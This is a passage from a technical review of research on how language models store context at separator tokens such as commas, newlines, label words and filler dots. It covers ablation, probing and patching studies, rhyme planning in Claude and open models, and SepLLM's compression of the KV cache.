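Accuracy can fall simply because the model stops answering with an allowed label, even if it hasn't lost knowledge of the examples. On news classification, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9% when it could read only the content and the labels. Random choice among the four possible labels would score about 25%, so the model was mostly not answering with one of them. Much of what it gets from "Answer:" may be the instruction to produce a label, which requires no summary of the articles.

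It is also unclear which tokens produced the stopword results. When OpenLlama 3B could attend to the content and the stopwords but not the template, its accuracy matched the content-only condition to the first decimal on all six tasks. Access to hundreds of commas and conjunctions would normally change at least a few answers, so perhaps both runs blocked the same tokens in practice. Bai and colleagues say they block newlines whenever they remove either category that contains them. If the stopword-only condition kept the newlines, these could account for much of its success.

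Gemma 3 4B, an open model from 2025, doesn't have this oddity. On three of the tasks, it averaged 18.0% with only the content, 80.4% with only the stopwords and 85.6% with only the template. With content and stopwords but no template, it reached 81.4%. For this model, the stopwords provide most of what the new case needs, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of punctuation from that of words like "and".

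The words in a template matter as well as its punctuation, and it helps if they are meaningful and repeat from one example to the next. When Bai and colleagues replaced "Article" and "Answer" with random strings of letters but kept the colons and newlines, the average for Llama 33B fell from 81.6% to 68.2%. When the strings also differed between examples, it fell to 64.2%. The average for Llama 13B fell from 70.4% to 49.3% with the first change and to 24.3% with the second.

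### Information that gathers on label words

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies the labels that Bai and colleagues always kept. A label such as "Positive" comes after its review, so it can collect information from the review, as a comma can from its clause. But a label isn't a separator and has a clear meaning of its own.

Wang and colleagues started with GPT2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each layer $l$ they multiplied the attention weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights and added up the results over all heads $h$:

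$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

An entry of $I_l$ is large if a head attends strongly from one token to another and the loss is sensitive to that attention weight. The average entry was largest for attention from the labels to the text before them in early layers, and for attention from the end of the prompt to the labels in later layers. The relayed route in the soup example has the same two steps.

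They then tested the collecting step by stopping the labels from attending to any earlier words. This changed the model's answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect when done in the last five or to randomly chosen words instead of labels. They found the same pattern in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

The evidence for the reading step is weaker. The model tended to predict the label that received more attention from the final position in late layers, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This correlation would also appear if the model had already computed its answer and its heads then attended to the matching label.

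A compression experiment tests both steps together. Wang and colleagues discarded the examples and kept only the vectors that the model had computed at the labels and the formatting tokens, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". They compared this with vectors from random words plus the formatting tokens, and with simply putting the text of the labels and formatting tokens in the prompt. The agreement columns give the percentage of answers that stayed the same as with the full examples:

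| What the model keeps | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT2-XL agreement | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 51.9 | 100 | 56.8 | 100 |
| Vectors of labels and formatting | 45.0 | 79.5 | 55.6 | 89.1 |
| Vectors of formatting and random words, best of 20 sets | 41.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 71.1 |
| Vectors of formatting and random words | 40.0 | 49.0 | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| Text of labels and formatting only | 38.8 | 51.1 | 40.8 | 53.5 |

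The second and last rows use the same tokens, but only in the second did the model compute their vectors with the examples present. This raises GPT-J's accuracy by 14.8 points, so the vectors must contain information from the examples that the tokens alone don't express.

But the label vectors weren't enough on their own. Without the formatting tokens, the models favoured common words like "the" over the labels, much as Llama 2 7B apparently did when it couldn't read the template. The formatting tokens include colons, so the compression that worked also kept separators.

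### Does the token have to be a separator?

The two studies of few-shot prompts support each other more than their titles suggest. Bai and colleagues never removed the labels, and Wang and colleagues needed the formatting tokens, so neither study shows that one kind of token can store the necessary information without the other.

A label or the word "Canada" can store context, as the second "movie" did in GPT-2 small. Like a period, these tokens come after the information they store.

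Position can't be the whole explanation, or the random words in Wang's experiment would have done better. But most of those words were probably inside a review, where they couldn't attend to the text after them, so the comparison mixes a token's position with its identity. Putting each label before its review would help separate the two, because the label could then no longer attend to its review. If its vector remained just as useful, its role would depend more on being a label than on summarising the text.

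Separators can be tested the same way, by putting an ordinary word where the separator would be, as in "The city of Chicago is in Canada today". Separators might still have an advantage, because Bai's results suggest that a model can more easily use tokens that recur in the same role. Perhaps this is because later heads can learn to attend to them. Periods and newlines recur throughout ordinary text, while "Answer:" recurs only within a prompt, so training would favour separators, but a model could still use other tokens.

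### A rhyme word at the newline

Sentiment, truth and labels all concern text that the model has already read. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that a newline can also hold information about a word the model hasn't written yet. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

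To follow the computation, the researchers trained a second network of 30 million units, called features, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature is active on only a small share of text and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. At the newline after "grab it", before the model had started the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them, and they in turn made the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit".

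The imitation isn't perfect, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the result by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the features for the planned words at the newline, or adding features for other words, strongly changed the probabilities of the final word. In one experiment, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

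They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, the new second line ended in "verdant green" and no longer rhymed. One of the sample lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

The success rate shows that a word researchers put at the newline can control the ending, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their set may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

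### The same newline in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, but Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word at the end of the second line and tested them on another 200.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline did much better than probes at the words the model wrote next. In Gemma 3, the largest gap between the newline and the first word of the second line grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. On ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did, so newlines in couplets hold unusual information about what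 comes later.

Patching, however, showed that only Gemma 3 27B made measurable use of the copy of the rhyme at the newline. Ma and Rui replaced the residual stream at the newline with one from a first line that had a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. The rate reached 63% at layer 33 in Gemma 3 27B but stayed close to zero in the other models, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those models, so they read the rhyme from that word.

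In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the newline at around layer 30. Patching the rhyme word works well in early layers but much less well from then on, while patching the newline becomes effective. A few attention heads move the information, and the most focused of them, in layer 30, directs about 99% of its attention from the newline to the rhyme word. The comma between the two therefore doesn't relay the rhyme for this head.

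Ma and Rui found no measurable effect when they patched any single head, and almost none when they patched the top three. Patching five together changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. When they patched only what these five heads copy from the rhyme word, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the entire vector.

The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is too large to be due to sampling chance. Ma and Rui report that Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What's the plan?* by adding vectors to the residual stream. Most of the open models they tested, which had up to 30 billion parameters, kept the rhyme information at the last word of the line.

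### How a plan differs from a summary

A newline can store a summary, such as "the last line ended with the sound of 'grab it'", or a plan, such as "the next line will end with 'rabbit'". The model has to derive both from the first line, but to form the plan it must also choose "rabbit" from several words that would fit, and nothing in the text determines that choice.

Ma and Rui swapped one rhyme for another, but this can't show whether the newline stores a planned word or only the rhyme sound. A new sound at the newline would change the ending even if the model chose the word only when it reached the end of the line. Their probes don't settle the question either, since a probe could learn which words are common endings for each sound. Gemma's newline may therefore hold a summary of the rhyme without a planned word.

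The better test is to change the planned word but keep the rhyme sound the same. Lindsey and colleagues did this by suppressing "rabbit", which left "habit" as the other candidate. Claude then ended the line with "habit" and also changed the words in the middle to lead up to it. Because "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme, a stored sound would not explain the change. In the original line, the "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", which begins the comparison with a starving rabbit.

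The newline's entry in the KV cache stays fixed while the model writes the next line. A summary of the first line stays valid because that line doesn't change either, but a plan for the next line can become outdated. Software usually picks each word partly at random, and an unlucky choice early in the line can make "rabbit" a poor ending. Later tokens then have to override the plan with information of their own.

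## Reconstructing earlier text from one token, and removing punctuation

A probe tests for something the researcher chose in advance, such as a sentiment, a truth value or a rhyme. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much of the preceding text another network can regenerate from a single token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words like "the". When they deleted such tokens from prompts, models answered fewer questions correctly. They concluded that models store important context on tokens that look unimportant.

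### Regenerating the text before a comma

Take the comma after "The soup was cold". The model has a vector for it in each of its $L$ layers. A pooling layer combines these vectors linearly, and a small two-layer network turns the result into one embedding:

$$e_i = g(f([h_i^1, h_i^2, \ldots, h_i^L]))$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at token $i$ in layer $l$, $f$ is the pooling layer and $g$ is the small network. A copy of the original model receives $e_i$ and tries to write out the text before the comma. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained the pooling layer, the small network and the copy on simple stories, textbook passages and code. The score for token $i$ is

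$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. A lower score means that the copy can recover more of the text.

The copy generates one token at a time, so the score is the sum of the losses on each token. Suppose it has already generated "The soup was". Without information from the comma, it might give "cold" a probability of 5%, for a loss of −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. If $e_i$ raises the probability to 80%, the loss drops to about 0.2.

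On random fragments of Wikipedia, determiners (words like "the" and "this") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in every model tested from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use determiners and punctuation to collect the meaning of the text so far.

Determiners also get low scores, which is hard to explain by segment boundaries. The "the" in "the bread" opens a phrase, so closing a segment, as a comma does, can't be the general reason for a low score. The scores may instead reflect what a token's vector needs to contain to help predict the next token. Almost any noun can follow "the", so the prediction depends on what the text is about, while "was" is a good guess after "soup" in many contexts. If this explains the scores, they should be lowest wherever the next word depends most on the topic, whether or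 not the token is a separator.

### Other influences on the score

As written, the formula adds up the loss over all the preceding tokens, so longer texts get higher scores. If each token adds 2 to the score, the comma in the soup example scores 8, with four tokens before it, and the period scores 18, with nine. Razzhigaev and colleagues also call the score a cross-entropy loss, which software usually averages over tokens. Averaging removes the direct effect of length, but a vector of fixed length may still preserve four tokens better than forty. They don't describe any comparison at equal prefix lengths. This probably matters more for determiners, which can open a text, than for commas, which normally can't. Comparing only tokens at the same position, such as the twentieth, would show whether prefix length explains the differences in score.

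The score also reflects general language patterns the copy has learned, so a prefix can score well because it is easy to guess, even if the comma's vector describes it poorly. The published method does not separate these cases. Subtracting the score the copy gets from a comma's embedding without any context would show what the comma adds.

The design of the decoder may favour some tokens too. Razzhigaev and colleagues fitted a single matrix to map the vectors of all tokens from one layer to the next, then measured the error for each token. Tokens with low $C$ tended to have small errors. The correlation was 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.48 in OPT-6.7B, but only 0.05 in Llama-3-8B, so the "strong" correlation described in their abstract holds for only some of the models. These tokens may have low $C$ simply because vectors that change in a regular way are easier to combine with a linear pooling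 layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder's architecture and training could affect the results.

### Every token identifies the text before it

In one sense, a comma can't hold more information about earlier text than any other token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give the same vector at their last token. For prompts $s$ and $s'$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they consider the squared distance between the two vectors:

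$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The operations in a transformer are smooth enough that $h$ is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set that a random draw hits with probability 0. It is nonzero for some parameters, such as those that make a head at the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting parameters therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability 1, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six trained models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

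Averaged over many texts, $C$ can't be lower than the uncertainty a perfect decoder would still have. According to the proof, that uncertainty is zero for both "soup" and the comma, at least with exact arithmetic. In that case, a difference between their scores can only reflect how easily this particular decoder can extract the information.

Ease of access also matters to the model, because an attention head can't make much use of a difference in the tenth decimal place. But the decoder here is an entire language model trained for this one job, while a head copies from the comma through a fixed matrix. The decoder also pools information from all layers, and a head in layer 10 can't read what the comma holds in layer 25. So a low score isn't good evidence that any head can read the clause from the comma.

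Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the vectors at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then repeats this for each later token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the vectors at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

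### Deleting punctuation and stopwords

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted tokens from the prompts of two benchmarks to see whether performance changed. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong-4k has questions about a few simple facts hidden in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. Their stopwords don't include punctuation, unlike those in Bai's study. For the last column, GPT-4o chose which stopwords and punctuation marks to delete.

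| Model | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stopwords | Neither stopwords nor punctuation | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.386 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.377 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.423 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.359 | 0.350 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.430 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.351 | 0.403 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.322 | 0.346 |
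| **BABILong-4k** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.387 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.373 | 0.322 | 0.368 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.388 | 0.359 | 0.389 | 0.331 | 0.307 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.308 |

The paper gives no error bars, but removing punctuation lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, so the effect is probably real. It is small on MMLU, where guessing among four answers gives an accuracy of 0.25. Llama-3-8B scores 0.180 above that with the full text, and it loses 6% of this margin without punctuation and 36% without stopwords. Punctuation matters more on BABILong, where removing it harms Mistral-7B's accuracy as much as removing stopwords does.

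Punctuation and determiners, which include articles such as "the", gave the best reconstructions of earlier text. Yet removing articles barely changes Llama-3-8B's score on BABILong, which is 0.388 with them and 0.389 without them. A decoder can apparently recover a lot of text from a token that the model doesn't need for the task.

Deleting tokens also changes the text itself. Without punctuation, the soup example reads "The soup was cold the bread was stale Overall the meal was", and a reader has to work out where each clause ends. Without stopwords, it becomes something like "soup cold, bread stale. Overall meal". Many stopword lists include "not", and deleting it can change the right answer.

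The GPT-4o condition is an attempt to avoid such damage. GPT-4o was instructed to delete tokens only when this left the meaning unchanged. If deleting all stopwords and punctuation would change the meaning, however, it was to delete those that contributed least, so some loss of meaning was allowed. On BABILong, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly worse with this selective deletion than when all stopwords and punctuation were removed. If the harm came from losing tokens that store context, deleting fewer of them should have done less harm. The differences may be noise, or GPT-4o may have made other changes while copying out thousands of tokens.

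In the ablation experiments on Pythia-2.8b, the commas stayed in the text and only their vectors changed. Deleting entries from the KV cache also lets the model read the full text first. If punctuation is deleted from the prompt, the model never reads it, so a drop in accuracy can come from broken grammar, a missing boundary, or the loss of the context stored or the computation done at those tokens.

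### Dots as extra computation

Each token, even a meaningless one, gives the model another position at which to compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a transformer can use rows of dots for this extra computation. They trained a Llama model with 34 million parameters on lists of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. The model had to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each place. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

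With twelve entries of three digits each, the model got 66% right when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% right with dots between the problem and the answer. Pfau and colleagues had in mind a solution in which each dot adds up one pair of entries, a later layer looks for a third entry that fits, and the last token reads the result from the dots. On an easier task, accuracy was 78.7% without filler and 93.6% with filler that repeated the input with dots in between.

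They then tested whether the dots held useful results by freezing the model and retraining only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. The model reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the dots. The retrained layer might have computed the results itself, so they repeated the test on problems that a model can solve without dots. On those, it reached 100% with only 2% of the dots. Razzhigaev's decoder, which is far more flexible than one attention layer, lacks such a control.

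Models learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions whose steps they could carry out in parallel. Models trained on dots alone did no better with them than without them. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't benefit from filler either.

Some very large models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", with filler between the question and "Answer:". DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such sums rose from 54% to about 72%. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect from causal masking.

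The filler tokens also relayed information from the question to the answer. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, attention from the answer position to the question fell from 15.8% to between 3% and 4%, while 18% went to the 100 filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues decoded the filler dots by applying the model's final output step to their intermediate vectors, a technique called the logit lens. When a question needed two facts, the first appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared just before the answer, in the last layers.

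To test whether the model uses these vectors, they took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the cache entries of 100 dots from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the question the dots came from typically rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among all possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. A dot can therefore carry information that the answer depends on, even when it doesn't end a clause. Counting ("1 2 3") and the alphabet helped about as much as dots, so the token doesn't have to be a punctuation mark.

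Lost computation could thus explain part of the harm from deleting punctuation, but probably not much. The models in the deletion tests have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion and Kimi K2 has a trillion. Even Qwen 3 480B gained only 4 points on one of Brauer's tasks and nothing on addition. A BABILong prompt also still has thousands of positions without its commas. Replacing each comma with a neutral symbol instead of deleting it would control for lost computation, because the number of positions would stay the same.

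### Replacing the separator between examples

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* makes such a replacement at one place in the prompt, the boundary between worked examples. The study tried 30 different characters there and left the questions and examples unchanged. The accuracy on MMLU, in percent, varied widely:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7 (ampersand) | 52.0 (newline) |
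| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 80.2 (exclamation mark) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 (hash) | 65.0 (exclamation mark) |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 30.8 (question mark) | 60.2 (exclamation mark) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 (question mark) | 78.6 (at sign) |

These differences are much larger than the 1.1 points that Llama-3-8B lost when all punctuation was removed. So small changes in format can lower a model's score by many points even when the content and the number of separators stay the same. The character's usual role also doesn't predict the result well. Exclamation marks and question marks both end sentences, but one was the best choice for several models and the other was among the worst.

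Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on common-sense questions from 29.9% to 57.8%. Much of the original loss may therefore have come from the models failing to recognise where one example ended. But naming the separator could also change what a model stores there, so these gains don't rule out storage as a cause.

This sensitivity isn't inevitable. After fine-tuning on public instruction data, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with all 30 characters.

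In the study's key-lookup task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. According to an appendix, the study measured the 25% rise in attention to the right key using feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how the output changes. The 25% is therefore a rise in the right key's influence on the output, and the attention weights themselves may have changed by a different amount. Neither measurement tests whether the newline stores anything about the example before it.

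### Features that mark a boundary

A period seems to store, among other things, the fact that a sentence has ended. Researchers can look for such information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) catalogued 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT5-mini generated a short description of each feature from the 16 contexts in which the feature was most active.

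The appendix lists 17 features under punctuation, and all 17 descriptions mention the boundary of a sentence, clause or similar unit. Several describe little more than the period itself. A few are narrower, including one that responds to periods before an explanation, such as a sentence that starts with "This is because", and one that responds to sentence boundaries in academic and historical prose. The feature for academic and historical prose must depend on the surrounding text, so a feature can both mark a boundary and hold some context.

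The descriptions are not very reliable. GPT5-mini's input marked the active token with double angle brackets, and in more than a dozen cases it described the feature as a response to the brackets. If all 16 contexts show a period, it could also easily write "end of sentence" for a feature that tracks something less obvious about the clause before the period. Marcílio-Jr and Eler grouped the features by their descriptions, so a feature that stores a topic at periods would probably appear under that topic. The catalogue is good evidence that SmolLM2 has many boundary features, but not that they make up most of what it stores at periods.

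Boundary features could explain why accuracy falls without punctuation, since later tokens would lose the signal that separates one fact from the next. The low reconstruction scores must have another cause, because a boundary feature that is the same after "cold" and "superb" doesn't help a decoder choose between them. Removing these features from the vector at each period, without changing the text or the rest of the vector, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from missing boundaries.

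## SepLLM: keeping separators and discarding the words between them

If a comma holds what later tokens need from its clause, a model should be able to drop the clause's words from the KV cache and keep only the comma. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to compress the cache. It keeps the entries for separators, the first few tokens and the most recent tokens, and discards the rest. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored almost as well with less than half of its cache as with all of it.

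This result is more useful in practice than one from probing or patching, but it is harder to interpret. SepLLM keeps hundreds of recent tokens alongside the separators, and those recent tokens could account for much of the score.

### StreamingLLM and the text it gives up

SepLLM extends StreamingLLM, which keeps only the attention sinks at the start of a text and a window of recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested different numbers of initial tokens and chose four. In Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 cache entries in total, perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Keeping eight lowered it only to 9.54.

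StreamingLLM also renumbers the tokens. Llama models compute attention scores partly from the distance between two tokens, and they perform badly when distances are longer than those in training. Suppose the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is working on token 9. StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens positions 0 to 7. It stores the keys without their positions and adds the new positions at every step. The positions never exceed the size of the cache, however long the text is.

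StreamingLLM let models run stably on 4 million tokens, but *SelKV* (2026) notes that it sacrifices all the context between the initial tokens and the recent window. Xiao and colleagues also point out that it doesn't extend a model's context. According to *BellowsKV* (2026), nearly every later method keeps both the initial tokens and a recent window. SepLLM keeps these and also the separators between them.

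Chen and colleagues chose to keep separators because of a pattern in attention maps. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct read a problem that begins "Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends in April", commas and periods received more attention than nouns and verbs. The researchers infer that the model compresses each segment into its separator.

The BERT studies showed why raw attention weights don't establish this. The attention maps printed in full also come from only one head in each of the first three layers, and in the first layer a period can't yet hold any information about Natalia. The 2026 survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* also advises against judging a token's importance by attention scores alone.

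In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest that separators attract attention because they are common in the training text. That would explain the attention maps even if separators don't summarize the text before them. They add that tokens with high mutual attention take in more information from each other. However, the attention a comma receives doesn't show how much information it has collected, so the evidence for summaries has to come from how well SepLLM works.

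### The mask and a ten-token example

SepLLM changes attention with a mask $M$, a table of ones and zeros. The score between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ becomes

$$\Lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k} & \text{if } M_{ij} = 1 \\ -\infty & \text{if } M_{ij} = 0 \end{cases}$$

and softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly 0. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if token $j$ is one of the first $a$ tokens, a separator, or one of the $n$ tokens closest to $i$, which Chen and colleagues call neighbouring tokens. All heads use the same mask.

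Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the input "ABC,DE.FG\n", in which each letter stands for a word and "\n" is a newline. Let the model keep one initial token and two neighbours, counting the token it has just processed as one of the two:

| Token just processed | Entries the model keeps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C | A, B, C | 3 of 3 |
| comma | A, C, comma | 3 of 4 |
| D | A, comma, D | 3 of 5 |
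| E | A, comma, D, E | 4 of 6 |
| period | A, comma, E, period | 4 of 7 |
| F | A, comma, period, F | 4 of 8 |
| G | A, comma, period, F, G | 5 of 9 |
| newline | A, comma, period, G, newline | 5 of 10 |

At the end, five of the ten entries remain, and B, C, D, E and F are gone. As a text gets longer, the initial and neighbouring tokens make up a smaller share of it, so the share of entries the model keeps approaches the share of tokens that are separators.

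With such a small window, the comma can't attend to B, but it can still receive information about B from C, which attended to B in an earlier layer. In the experiments, the window has at least 64 tokens, so a separator can usually attend to its whole segment.

SepLLM also applies the mask while the model processes the prompt, so the last tokens of a long prompt never attend directly to distant words. This makes it stricter than evicting words after the model has processed the whole prompt.

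### Four caches for a text without end

In a very long text, even the separators would eventually fill the memory. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a version with a fixed maximum size, $c$, divided into four caches. One of their settings has $c = 324$:

| Cache | Contents | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The first tokens of the text | $a = 4$ |
| Separator | Separators from text that has left the window | up to $s = 32$ |
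| Past window | Tokens that have left the local window and await compression | 0 to 64, once the separator cache is full |
| Local window | The most recent tokens | $w = 224$ |

New tokens enter the local window and push its oldest tokens into the past window. When the total reaches $c$, the software moves the separators in the past window to the separator cache and discards the rest. In the released code, *SepCache*, a full separator cache drops its oldest entries to make room. The code requires $a + s + w < c$ to leave space for a past window.

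Once the separator cache is full, the number of recent tokens rises from $w$ to $c - a - s$, drops back to $w$ at the next compression, and starts again. Here it moves between 224 and 288, with an average of 256. The initial tokens and separators add 36:

$$\frac{w + (c - a - s)}{2} + a + s = \frac{w + c + a + s}{2} = \frac{224 + 324 + 4 + 32}{2} = 292$$

Chen and colleagues report this average. StreamingLLM with the same maximum always holds 324 entries once its cache is full, so SepLLM holds about 10% fewer on average.

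On a collection of 100 books, SepLLM's perplexity over 4 million tokens was 34.5 with this setting, compared with 36.1 for StreamingLLM. With room for 64 separators it was 33.9. The advantage varies between models. The table shows perplexity over 64,000 tokens with a maximum of 800 entries. The Falcon figures come from the December 2024 version of *SepLLM*:

| Model | StreamingLLM | SepLLM | Average entries in SepLLM |
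|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37.9 | 33.4 | 562 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15.9 | 15.8 | 562 |
| Falcon-40B | 11.09 | 11.07 | 690 |

Perplexity falls by 12% in Llama-3-8B but by less than 1% in the other two. SepLLM still saves memory in all three because it matches StreamingLLM with fewer entries.

The model can keep running for 4 million tokens, but its memory is much shorter. If a separator occurs every ten tokens, 32 of them reach back only 320 tokens beyond the window, so the model no longer has any entry for a character who last appeared in the previous chapter.

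The separators in the cache don't seem to replace the sinks at the start of the text. On Wikipedia articles, removing the initial tokens raised StreamingLLM's perplexity at 20,000 tokens from 8.9 to 10.9, and SepLLM's from 8.8 to 12.5. If the separators also served as sinks, SepLLM's perplexity should have risen less than StreamingLLM's, but it rose more. This would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that the start token is the only sink in Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues don't name the model for this test, but they chose Llama 3 for streaming.

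Missing sinks may also explain a result that Chen and colleagues attribute to differences between attention heads. They limited 30 of Llama's 32 heads to a window of 288 tokens and let the other two attend to everything. Accuracy on MMLU was 29%, barely above guessing. StreamingLLM limits all 32 heads to a smaller window and reaches 62%, but it also keeps three initial tokens. If the 30 limited heads in Chen's test could not attend to those tokens, that alone could have caused the low score.

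### Llama-3-8B-Instruct with half of its cache

The main test uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any further training. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the prompt contains eight worked examples with step-by-step solutions. MMLU prompts contain five worked examples. SepLLM keeps three initial tokens, 256 neighbours and all separators. Chen and colleagues tested StreamingLLM with the same window and with a larger one that uses as much memory on GSM8K as SepLLM does:

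| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K cache | MMLU accuracy | MMLU cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 77.79 | 100% | 65.72 | 100% |
| SepLLM, 256 neighbours | 77.18 | 47.36% | 64.68 | 44.61% |
| StreamingLLM, 380 neighbours | 70.89 | 47.54% | 63.39 | 52.50% |
| StreamingLLM, 256 neighbours | 69.67 | 26.00% | 62.10 | 37.73% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the sampling error of each score is about 1.2 points. SepLLM's score is statistically indistinguishable from full attention's, but its lead of more than 6 points over StreamingLLM is too large to be chance, so keeping the separators clearly helps. On MMLU the differences are smaller, but SepLLM still scores higher than the larger StreamingLLM while using less memory.

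The humanities MMLU score for StreamingLLM with 256 neighbours looks like a misprint. It is listed as 62.10, the same as the overall score and higher than the 60.49 for full attention. The other three subject groups average about 65.8, so the humanities score must be below 62.10 to produce that overall score. Weighting each group by its number of questions gives a humanities score of about 55.

With that correction, the scores show where separators help least. The last column gives the share of StreamingLLM's loss that SepLLM recovers by keeping the separators:

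| Subjects | Full attention | StreamingLLM, 256 neighbours | SepLLM | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 60.49 | about 55 | 57.66 | about half |
| Science and mathematics | 56.61 | 54.49 | 56.49 | 94% |
| Social sciences | 76.50 | 73.06 | 76.21 | 92% |
| Other | 72.19 | 69.78 | 72.19 | 100% |

Question length is a likely reason. The humanities group includes law and history, where a question often includes a long case description or source text. Part of the question may then fall outside the window, and the model has to answer from what the separators hold. In most other subjects, the question fits in the window and the model loses only the worked examples. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy by question length, which would test this.

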